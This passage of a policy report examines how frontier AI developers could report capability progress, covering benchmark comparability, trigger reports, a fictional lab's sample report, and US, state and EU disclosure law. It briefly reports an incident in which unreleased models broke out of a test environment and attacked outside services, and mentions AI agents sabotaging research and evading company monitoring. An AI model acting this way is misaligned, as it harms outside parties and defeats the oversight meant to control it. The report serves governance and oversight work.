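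| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of internal models | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Public, regulators, trusted third parties | Public summary, confidential detail |
| Delaney and colleagues | Means, motive, opportunity | Within 14 days of a rise in risk, and at least quarterly | Regulators; redacted summary for the public | More detail after bigger changes |
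| Frontier Model Forum | Methods and results of biological tests | No schedule | Public, trusted networks or a few parties | Three tiers |

None of the five would give laboratories a common picture of one another's progress. Kolt and colleagues would include rivals among the recipients but withhold the relevant figures from them. Belfield and the two 2026 proposals cover those figures but would send the sensitive ones to governments or third parties. The Forum's trusted networks can include rivals, but the results they share concern biology.

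Several items in the Forum's scheme can change tier depending on the result, which makes sense in biology but would work badly for progress data. For example, a report would normally name the models tested, but not if that would point people to a dangerous weakness. If a company published its capability score every quarter except when the score jumped, the figure would be missing when people most needed it, and rivals would guess why. A progress report should decide who will receive each field before anyone knows the result.

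### Making the figures comparable

Two companies' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because developers may run and score it differently unless they standardise it carefully (Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop a detailed checklist for reporting such tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but they think it would be fairly simple to extend to areas such as AI self-improvement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used it to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shows that one checklist can work across companies.

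#### The same test and a named model

Every company has to use the same fixed version of the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark. OpenAI replaced its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones for the o3 report, to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but nobody could fairly compare OpenAI's result with a rival's score on the original version.

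The report also has to identify the exact model version and the safeguards that were active during testing. A company may have one version that refuses dangerous requests and another that answers them, and a refusal on a hacking or biology test can look like a lack of ability.

#### Effort to get the best performance

Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a test. If the company gives it four independent attempts at each task and counts the best one, the expected score rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A rival that allowed one attempt would report 30% for an equally good model.

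Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about how much of this to publish. Many wanted full disclosure, but others worried that it would help people misuse the models, so the brief reserves the details for trusted networks. It suggests that companies could still publish the number of hours spent or general principles such as the use of tools. A progress report also needs the number of attempts and the time limit, because a score means little without them and they reveal almost nothing about how a company trains its models. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies show them to an independent body and include its statement in the report.

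#### Error ranges

The report should give a 95% range for each score, along with the number of tasks and runs. A score of 60% on a 200-task test has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% range runs from about 53% to 67%, so a rival that scored 65% might be no better. Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck on individual attempts, but it doesn't help if the 200 tasks happen to suit one company's model.

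#### A common date and notice of changes

Companies need to say when they measured a model, because progress is fast enough for the date to matter. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, two companies that were equally capable throughout a quarter would appear about 3.5 points apart if one measured at the start and the other at the end, which is slightly more than the gap between the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also need to say whether a model has finished training, because an unfinished one may still improve a great deal.

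Even good tests eventually have to change, and Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Whenever a test or method changes, each company should score at least one model under both the old and new versions, so that readers can separate real progress from the effect of the change. Delaney and colleagues would have companies explain any field they leave blank, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

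### Calendar reports and trigger reports

Quarterly reports are easy to compare and enforce, but they can arrive late. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days. A company could finish a much better model the day after reporting and use it for almost three months before anyone else heard about it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's December chart includes internal models from August, September and November 2026, so one quarterly report could easily have to cover two new models.

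A report triggered by a jump in capability arrives sooner. Under the IAPS guide, a company would have 14 days to update its report if a model became more capable, more prone to misbehave or less well controlled than assumed in the previous report. Time horizons grow by only about 9% in 14 days at the recent pace.

But triggers are hard to define. Suppose a company has to report any rise of five points on a capability index. If it compares each model with the one before, three successive rises of two points will not trigger a report, although they add up to six. Comparing each model with the last one reported solves that problem. Measurement error is harder to deal with. If each score has an independent standard error of two points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. A real rise of six points would then have more than a one-in-three chance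 of measuring below five and going unreported.

The choice of baseline also affects what counts as a jump. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got earlier, and that AI coding agents were not the cause. A trigger based on each company's own trend would have caught both changes, but one based on the best model anywhere might have missed the start of Anthropic's, while the company was still catching up.

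Both baselines are useful, but a company can easily apply only its own, because no company knows how good its rivals' internal models are. A trigger report should also give the suspected cause. If OpenAI's loss fell quickly because the company had applied a backlog of research all at once, as gw argues, the fall is less alarming than it would be if AI were accelerating the research.

A threshold on training compute avoids the problem of noisy scores but misses too many models. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which some US rules have used, would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

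Trigger reports are also not enough on their own, because a company that sends none may have had no change to report or may have failed to report one. Charnock and colleagues add that frequent triggers could strain staff and tempt companies to rush their reports. Like Delaney and colleagues, they combine triggers with a quarterly report, which seems right. The trigger report could be a short notice giving the new score, the baseline and the suspected cause, with the other fields left for the next quarterly report.

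### An illustrative report

The report below is an illustration covering the quarter ending 31 March. The laboratory, Larkmoor, and all its figures are fictional. The fields come from several sources, including two that are not general reporting proposals. The share of development work that AI leads is one of Anthropic's own measurements. The field on computing power comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to improving capabilities.

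"Third party" is short for a trusted third party that serves every participating laboratory. Uncertainty marked ± is a 95% range.

| Field | Value | Uncertainty | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | L7, newly pretrained; best public model is L6 | None | Government, third party; public on release | Charnock and colleagues |
| Capability index, fixed version | 181; last report 175 | ±3 | Government, third party | Delaney and colleagues |
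| AI research test, 200 tasks | 62%; last report 51% | ±7 points | Public | Charnock and colleagues |
| Elicitation on that test | One attempt per task, eight-hour limit, 120 staff hours | Staff hours ±10% | Public | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Change of method | Time limit was four hours; L7 scores 57% under it | ±7 points | Public | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Pretraining loss on a shared text | 0.240 bits per byte; last report 0.252 | ±0.002 | Third party | Kaplan |
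| Development work that AI leads | 31%; last report 24% | 25–37%, depending on the grader | Public | Anthropic |
| Research speed-up from AI | 1.6 times | 1.2–2.5 times | Third party | Delaney and colleagues |
| Computing power for capabilities research | 58% | 50–66%, depending on the definition | Government, third party | Dean and Larsen |
| Training-process changes that a human expert reviews | 64% | ±3 points | Government, third party | Charnock and colleagues |
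| Next training run | 1 May to 30 July, on 100,000 chips | End date ±2 weeks | Government | Belfield |
| Expected computing power for that run | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | ±20% | Government | Belfield |
| Expected index score after that run | 188 | 182–194 | Government, third party | Belfield |
| Monitoring plan for that run | Test every two weeks; pause if the index score passes 190 | Same as index score | Government, third party | Belfield |
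| Trigger notice | L7 rose more than five points on 12 March; notice sent 24 March | Same as index score | Government, third party | Delaney and colleagues |
| Strongest reason for doubt | Some research tasks resemble L7's training tasks | Size of effect unknown | Public | Delaney and colleagues |

The field on changes of method is very important here because five of the 11 points Larkmoor gained on the research test came from giving the model more time. The other six could partly be luck, or could come from the test's resemblance to L7's training tasks.

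The government can also check that the figures in the plan for the next run are consistent. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips running for 90 days will perform 90 × 86,400 × 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶, operations, which matches the figure Larkmoor gave. If Larkmoor had reported a tenth as much, the government would want to know what else the chips were doing. After the run, the government can compare the expected index score with the real one, since a laboratory that keeps underestimating its models' scores would be a poor judge of when to pause.

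Larkmoor's rivals receive only the public fields directly. The third party could give them a comparison based on the non-public fields, but under the reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose, only laboratories that had filed their own reports would receive it. One reason not to publish everything, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that rivals who saw Larkmoor moving a lot of computing power into its own research might feel they had to do the same.

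### Fields that still need a definition

Several rows in Larkmoor's report, such as expected capability, look more exact than they are. Belfield suggests that companies could express expected capability in the levels from their own safety policies, such as AI Safety Levels or Critical Capability Levels, but these differ between companies. An index score is easier to compare, but laboratories would still have to agree on how to forecast it and how wide the range should be.

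"Significant change" is also vague. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a date or a capability threshold should prompt a report, and Charnock and colleagues call for more concrete triggers. Under the IAPS guide, a rise in any one of means, motive or opportunity qualifies, so nearly every new model could count. The five-point trigger in the illustration is clear, but five is an arbitrary number.

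The split of computing power depends on what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's logs would record each job's type of work, user, chips, hours, model and data. In their example, capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's computing power, and 20% when the company is pacing itself. Somebody still has to classify each job, and a company under a limit would want to classify as much work as possible as safety research or product development.

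*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a classification designed to withstand such relabelling. The simplest robust rule would count everything a company does, but a limit based on it would also restrict safety research and service to customers. The paper's narrower definition exempts some of this work. In doubtful cases it errs towards counting harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up progress, and it largely ignores activities that use very little computing power. This is sensible for enforcing a limit, but it makes the figure a poor estimate of how much computing power improves capabilities. Larkmoor's 58% could be either a figure for enforcing a limit or an estimate of the computing power that improves capabilities, so the report would have to state the definition it used.

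The effect of AI on research is the hardest field to define. Delaney and colleagues note that survey answers depend on whether staff think of AI as making each researcher faster or as adding researchers who work in parallel. The two differ because ten researchers cannot finish ten experiments in a tenth of the time if each experiment depends on the last.

Delaney and colleagues also suggest reporting the fraction of software tasks in the company's own codebase that a model can solve. They concede that it is unclear how to count and weight the tasks, or how much human review a task can involve and still count as autonomous. Suppose a model can fix 90 small bugs that would each take a person six minutes, but fails at 10 redesigns that would each take 20 hours. It has completed 90% of the tasks, but only about 4% of the work measured in human time.

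## What must developers tell governments about their progress?

Frontier developers must tell governments a fair amount about their models' dangers but very little about how fast the models are improving. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have rules in force for the largest developers, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these rules requires regular reports on capability scores, computing power or the automation of AI research. Officials learn about progress mainly from the companies' risk assessments of their own models.

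| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Who | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
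| Filing on internal models | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California | No separate filing |
| When | Every three months, or another schedule the company sets | Every three months, or another schedule the regulator accepts | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; model report by release |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
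| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill.

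Most of the disclosures that California's SB 53 requires are public. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. That report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. But the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a model that only the company's own staff use does not need a transparency report, however capable it is.

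Every three months, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways, none of which is speeding up AI research: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

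SB 53 would therefore not require Larkmoor, the fictional laboratory in the illustrative report above, to send California its capability score, the share of development work that AI leads or its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Larkmoor could report that it had assessed its newest internal model, L7, and found no catastrophic risk from internal use. If that was true and Larkmoor had followed its own framework, the summary would probably comply. A conscientious company would also mention the jump in L7's score, since a more capable model may be harder to control. Although the law's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", it does not prescribe any fields, units or tests, so two companies could file summaries that can't be compared.

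The computing threshold may leave out even more. If the training figures Anthropic disclosed in December include reinforcement learning and other later training, as the legal definition does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would then have no duty to summarise the risks of using them internally, though it may do so anyway.

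California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. A threshold based on capability would follow the frontier better than one based on computing power. But the department also has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A company can tell more easily with a threshold based on computing power, because it plans in advance how much it will use but can only forecast its model's capability score.

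Few people will read the summaries, because the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the Office will produce a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law provides for no similar report on internal use. The law expressly allows officials to forward incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government but has no such provision for the summaries, so federal agencies may not see them either.

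Besides missing documents, a large developer can be penalized for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own safety framework. The penalty for breaking a framework lets companies make binding commitments. If a laboratory committed in its framework to sending the state a capability score every quarter, skipping a quarter would be a violation. But the penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vagueness in existing ones.

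### New York's power to ask for more

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one modelled closely on SB 53.

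New York adopted California's requirement for a quarterly summary of risk from internal use with little change. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the two states' requirements as matching, but a company needs the regulator's agreement to use a schedule other than quarterly in New York, while in California it only has to give written notice. New York's regulator may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and the summaries remain exempt from public disclosure when it does.

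Large developers have to register with New York State by 1 January. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the portal opened on 10 November. The form covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not its models' abilities. A week after the portal opened, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

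The law's most important provision for progress data, which the regulator has yet to use, lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore try to require something like Larkmoor's report without a new law. The act's findings mention the value of public information about frontier AI capabilities, which the office could cite if a company objected that the act is about catastrophic risk and that a benchmark score is not a risk. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparably broad power.

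Illinois's new law, SB 315, goes further on checking developers than on making them report. It requires yearly independent audits of their safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and it takes effect in 2027.

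### The European Union's forecasts and model reports

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, so the Act covers models that the California and New York laws don't. A company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their large training runs, the Commission can learn that a large model is coming well before it is finished, but it doesn't learn from the notice how good the model will be.

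The act also requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't follow the code must find another way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

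That chapter includes two things about progress that the state laws lack. First, a company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. The company's safety framework sets these tiers, usually by what a model can do. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions. The AI Office receives the framework, so it can compare several companies' estimates, but only roughly, because each company defines its own tiers.

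The second is the model report, which the company gives the AI Office by the time it releases a model. It describes the model's capabilities, how the company trained it and how it differs from the company's earlier models. It also covers how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which is the only reporting item in any of these regimes that explicitly concerns AI research automation. The chapter separately lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when looking for risks. The company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

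These requirements work poorly for a model that a company never releases. The report is due at release, and the act's preamble suggests that the duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its internal research model fits this description. The Commission could reply that a model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model is essential to the product. The wording supports either reading. This matters because the most capable research model may be the one a company least wants to sell.

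The EU's penalties are also much larger. A 3% fine on a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. New York's $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across US states and other countries, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. So far this consensus covers how companies promise to manage risk but does not include a common way to measure capability.

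### The training-run reports that Washington gave up

The US government used to require more from developers than it does now. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that allows the government to demand information from industry. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and its protections against theft or sabotage. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests and who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

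In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making this reporting quarterly and having companies include runs planned for the next six months. Larkmoor's next run, which is over the threshold, would have appeared in its first-quarter report. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. Starting the run would make a company a frontier developer under that law, but the company would not have to tell anyone that the run had begun.

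The proposed rule never became final. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If the rule had taken effect, it would have given the government several of the facts that Belfield wants disclosed before training, along with dangerous-capability results, but no common capability score. It would also have become outdated, because it used the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53.

### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

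Federal officials now depend largely on what companies choose to show them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, began doing this with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year, the Institute and its British counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

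Testing has an advantage over the filings described so far because the government can run the same tasks on every company's model instead of trusting the company's own score. But if testing is voluntary, companies can withhold models.

In September 2026, the administration turned to the companies' internal controls. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the 29th. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page document calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

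- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord set no deadlines, but Stan lists those that the White House published in December. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined anything.

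The first layer is relevant to progress data because it commits all six companies to measuring capability while a model is still in training. But the results go only to the board. The accord does not require a company to report capability scores, training runs, computing power, AI research automation or its auditor's findings to the government, the public or the other signatories. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to settle on a common report.

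The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange.

### Proposals for fuller reporting

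Two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, METR urged the new administration to consider bringing back reports on training runs. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) suggested that developers notify the government when a run passed a set level of computing power or capability. The capability threshold would have covered powerful models trained with little computing power. METR proposed building on a Commerce Department rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

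METR also wanted the government to measure AI research automation. It suggested asking leading developers for the ratio of computing power to labour in their research spending. Chan and colleagues put a similar figure on their list a year later. Federal surveys of business research could collect related data from the rest of the economy to show whether AI was replacing researchers there too. METR also wanted the US standards agency to lead the writing of formal standards for testing dangerous capabilities, including long autonomous work, automated AI research and the ability to subvert human control. It argued that developers could not ensure by themselves that such standards were created and followed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards authority, which will test that claim.

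The Institute for Progress has a longer list. IFP would like companies to disclose, among other things:

- how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones
- how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people
- how often people review or step in on each type of task
- how much of their progress comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning, better algorithms and better data

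Existing law requires little of this. Laws in California and New York require frameworks that cover internal use, but neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. According to IFP, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a July 2026 incident in which unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

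Even so, IFP recommends that companies publish the figures voluntarily, as OpenAI did with the design and training of GPT-3 in 2020, and that Congress require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. It considers the commercial worries manageable because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends. That may be true, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that companies guard their own figures much more closely. Under a voluntary norm, companies would probably publish the figures they least mind sharing.

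Two bills in Congress come closer to mandatory progress reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, much as they already do in California. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research and development. Despite the bill's name, this capability would trigger the duty to report even if nothing had gone wrong. It would be hard to decide what "materially" means, especially when research speeds up in small steps.

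OpenAI proposed its own federal framework in a June blueprint. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would write the three states' laws into federal law, bar states from regulating separately, and strengthen CAISI. A company would then file one summary instead of several. But if Congress simply copied the state laws, federal law wouldn't address progress either, and New York could no longer use its power to ask for more information.

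### The case against

Politicians have taken the objection about burden more seriously than any other. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An analysis for the California Assembly lists the trade group TechNet and others as opposing SB 53 unless amended, though some may have changed their position after late amendments.

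From January, a large developer on the default schedule will file eight summaries of internal use a year, four in each of two states, on top of its European reports. The laws let a company satisfy state incident rules by following equivalent federal ones, but they don't allow this for the summaries. This duplication is a good argument for having a single recipient, but a weak one against reporting capability figures. Companies of this size already track those figures for their own planning, and the revenue threshold spares small developers most of the work.

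Leaks are a more serious worry. An office that held every laboratory's scores, computing budget and training dates would be an obvious target for spies, and each additional recipient would increase the risk. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would let other states learn from New York's reports, but it would also give more people access to them. IFP generally prefers publication but accepts that some especially sensitive information may be suitable only for the federal government.

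Officials could also misuse the data. They might favour one company when awarding a contract, use an alarming score as leverage in an unrelated dispute, or push a lagging company to speed up for military reasons. IFP warns more generally against creating a regulatory apparatus that could later be used to concentrate power in a few companies. The state laws restrict who may see the internal-use summaries, but put far fewer limits on how officials may use them. A capability-reporting law could specify how the government may use the data, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does for its signatories.

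The last objection is that officials would not understand the data. California's recipient is an emergency-management agency and New York's is a financial regulator, and neither has spent years measuring language models. Even a specialist would struggle to interpret a capability score without knowing how the company tested the model. IFP agrees that the federal government lacks the institutions to keep up, and wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside the companies. It also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, so that its analysis of a sudden jump doesn't take months to reach someone who can act on it.

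## How can companies share progress data without giving away secrets?

Companies have several reasons to keep their progress figures secret, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, publishing a figure six months late makes it less useful to a rival but doesn't help a company worried about lawsuits.

### Why companies keep the figures secret

The most obvious worry is that the figures will help rivals catch up. Even a single number can help them, as Pachocki conceded about OpenAI's training losses. If one company's pretraining loss falls suddenly, the others can infer that pretraining deserves more money, even if they don't know what caused the fall.

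A company may also want to hide its research direction. How it divides its computing power or its researchers' time shows which ideas it expects to succeed. Chan and colleagues warn that a detailed breakdown of researchers' time could reveal strategic priorities or weaknesses. This information can stay valuable longer than a score, because a line of research may take years to produce results.

Other figures would not help a rival train a better model but could alarm investors and customers or help somebody sue the company. A company that is behind may not want to show how slowly its methods are improving. A high count of AI agents sabotaging research would hurt confidence in a company's products. Chan and colleagues point out that productivity trials could be awkward whatever the result. If people still add a lot to the AI's work, that undermines the marketing of AI agents, and if they add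 nothing, the public may worry about jobs. This is the least sympathetic reason for secrecy, since the public has an interest in these facts, but a company that expects honest figures to cause trouble may stop collecting them.

Some details are dangerous to publish. A description of how a model got past the company's monitoring, for example, would help an attacker do the same. In such cases, a company can usually publish a summary and withhold the details. Saying that AI agents cannot change live code without approval gives away much less than a full list of what they are allowed to do.

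Reports could also help a foreign government steal a model. A capability score shows which model is worth stealing, the training dates show when it will be ready, and the computing cluster's location shows where to look.

### What rivals could infer from each figure

| Indicator | What a rival could infer | A suitable way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score of an internal model | Who is ahead, and roughly how good the next product will be | Range for rivals, exact score for a third party |
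| Score on AI research tasks | Fairly little, since companies often publish good scores anyway | Publish |
| Pretraining loss | Whether a new method or a bigger training run has worked | Third party |
| Share of development work that AI leads | How far automation has gone, but not how the company did it | Publish, perhaps rounded |
| Research speed-up from AI | How quickly the company may pull ahead | Range |
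| Division of computing power | Research priorities, resources and productivity | Government or third party |
| Capital share of research spending | The balance between computing and staff, but no methods | Industry average |
| Size and dates of the next training run | When to expect a new model, and how big a bet it is | Government beforehand, public afterwards |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Weak points in the company's monitoring | Industry total, with details only for those who need them |

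Two figures that look harmless separately can reveal a lot together. The fictional company Larkmoor reports that it expects a score of 188 from a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival that used the same amount of computing power and scored only 182 would learn that Larkmoor has better methods or data. Designers of a reporting format therefore have to consider which fields each recipient will see together.

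### Delays, ranges and indexes

Delaying release works well for information that quickly loses its value, such as the start date of a training run, but poorly for data meant to give early warning. After six months, a capability score would be about seven points out of date at the recent pace, and time horizons would have more than tripled.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months (Mogensen and Stockton, *Beyond benchmarks*, a summary of a podcast interview). Cotra worries that a company far ahead of its rivals could release products only slightly better than theirs and keep its real lead secret. A long delay in publishing scores would allow this. Three months seems a reasonable compromise for the public, as long as someone outside the company gets the scores immediately.

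Companies could hide small differences by reporting ranges instead of exact scores. Larkmoor, for example, could report its score of 181 as "180 to 185". At 14 points a year, a company takes about four months to cross a five-point range, so some quarterly reports would show no change. Others would make a small change look larger, because a rise from 184 to 186 moves a company into the next range. If the companies agreed on a common limit, they could set the edge of a range there. With a limit of 190, the other companies would mainly need to know whether Larkmoor was below it, though they would probably also want some warning as it got close.

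A company could publish an index, which shows how fast a quantity is growing without revealing the quantity itself. Suppose Larkmoor used 200,000 chips for research in a base year and 300,000 the year after. It could publish these as 100 and 150. Rivals would learn that its computing power had grown by half but not how much it had. However, anyone who learns the real number for one year can work out all the others, and outsiders can already estimate some of these numbers from public information about data centres. Indexes also can't show who is ahead, since every company starts at 100.

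An index doesn't work for scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index either, because the scale is arbitrary. A rise from 160 to 174 is about 9%. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same progress would be a rise from 60 to 74, or 23%. A company that wants to hide its level on this scale should publish the change in points instead.

### Limiting who sees the figures

A company can also give exact figures to a few recipients and less precise ones to everyone else. Larkmoor could send its exact score to a third party immediately, a five-point range to the other laboratories that file reports, and the change since last year to the public. This works for almost any field, but every recipient has to keep its figures confidential, and the public has to trust people who have seen more, as METR's readers already do because of Anthropic's redactions.

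Mogensen and Stockton also discuss a government agency that would collect confidential figures, much as a central bank can demand information from banks. Cotra sees the appeal but prefers publication, because the useful indicators are still changing and working out what they mean will take an open scientific discussion. A small agency without enough technical staff might be too slow to interpret the evidence, and other people might not believe its warnings. Cotra asks how governments could have contained COVID-19 if nobody else had been able to see the epidemiological data.

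The case for publishing is strong for figures that would do little harm if released, such as scores on research tasks. It is weaker for figures on how companies divide their computing power, because companies would probably refuse to publish them. Sharing those figures with an agency is still better than showing them to no one outside the company, even if the agency understands them imperfectly.

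#### Protection from public-records requests

Anything a company gives to a US federal agency may become public if somebody requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran into this problem when it asked airlines for safety data. FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022) describes fear of release as an obstacle to voluntary sharing.

Congress responded with a law that lets the FAA withhold such information. The regulation, as eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules) reproduces it, requires the FAA to make five findings first:

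- The company provided the information voluntarily.
- The information concerns safety or security.
- Releasing it would discourage companies from providing more.
- Receiving it helps the FAA do its job.
- Withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety and security responsibilities.

An AI law could copy most of this list, but it would have to mention capability data explicitly, because a benchmark score isn't obviously safety information. It would also have to cover compulsory reports, as the exemptions in California and New York do.

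Such a law stops an agency from handing over its copy of a figure, but by itself it would not stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy. It therefore does more for companies worried about rivals than for companies worried about lawsuits, and it does not protect against spies.

### Pooling the figures

Companies could report to a third party that publishes only an industry-wide figure. Cotra raised this idea but doubted it would make companies truly anonymous, because there are "few enough of them that people would be able to guess".

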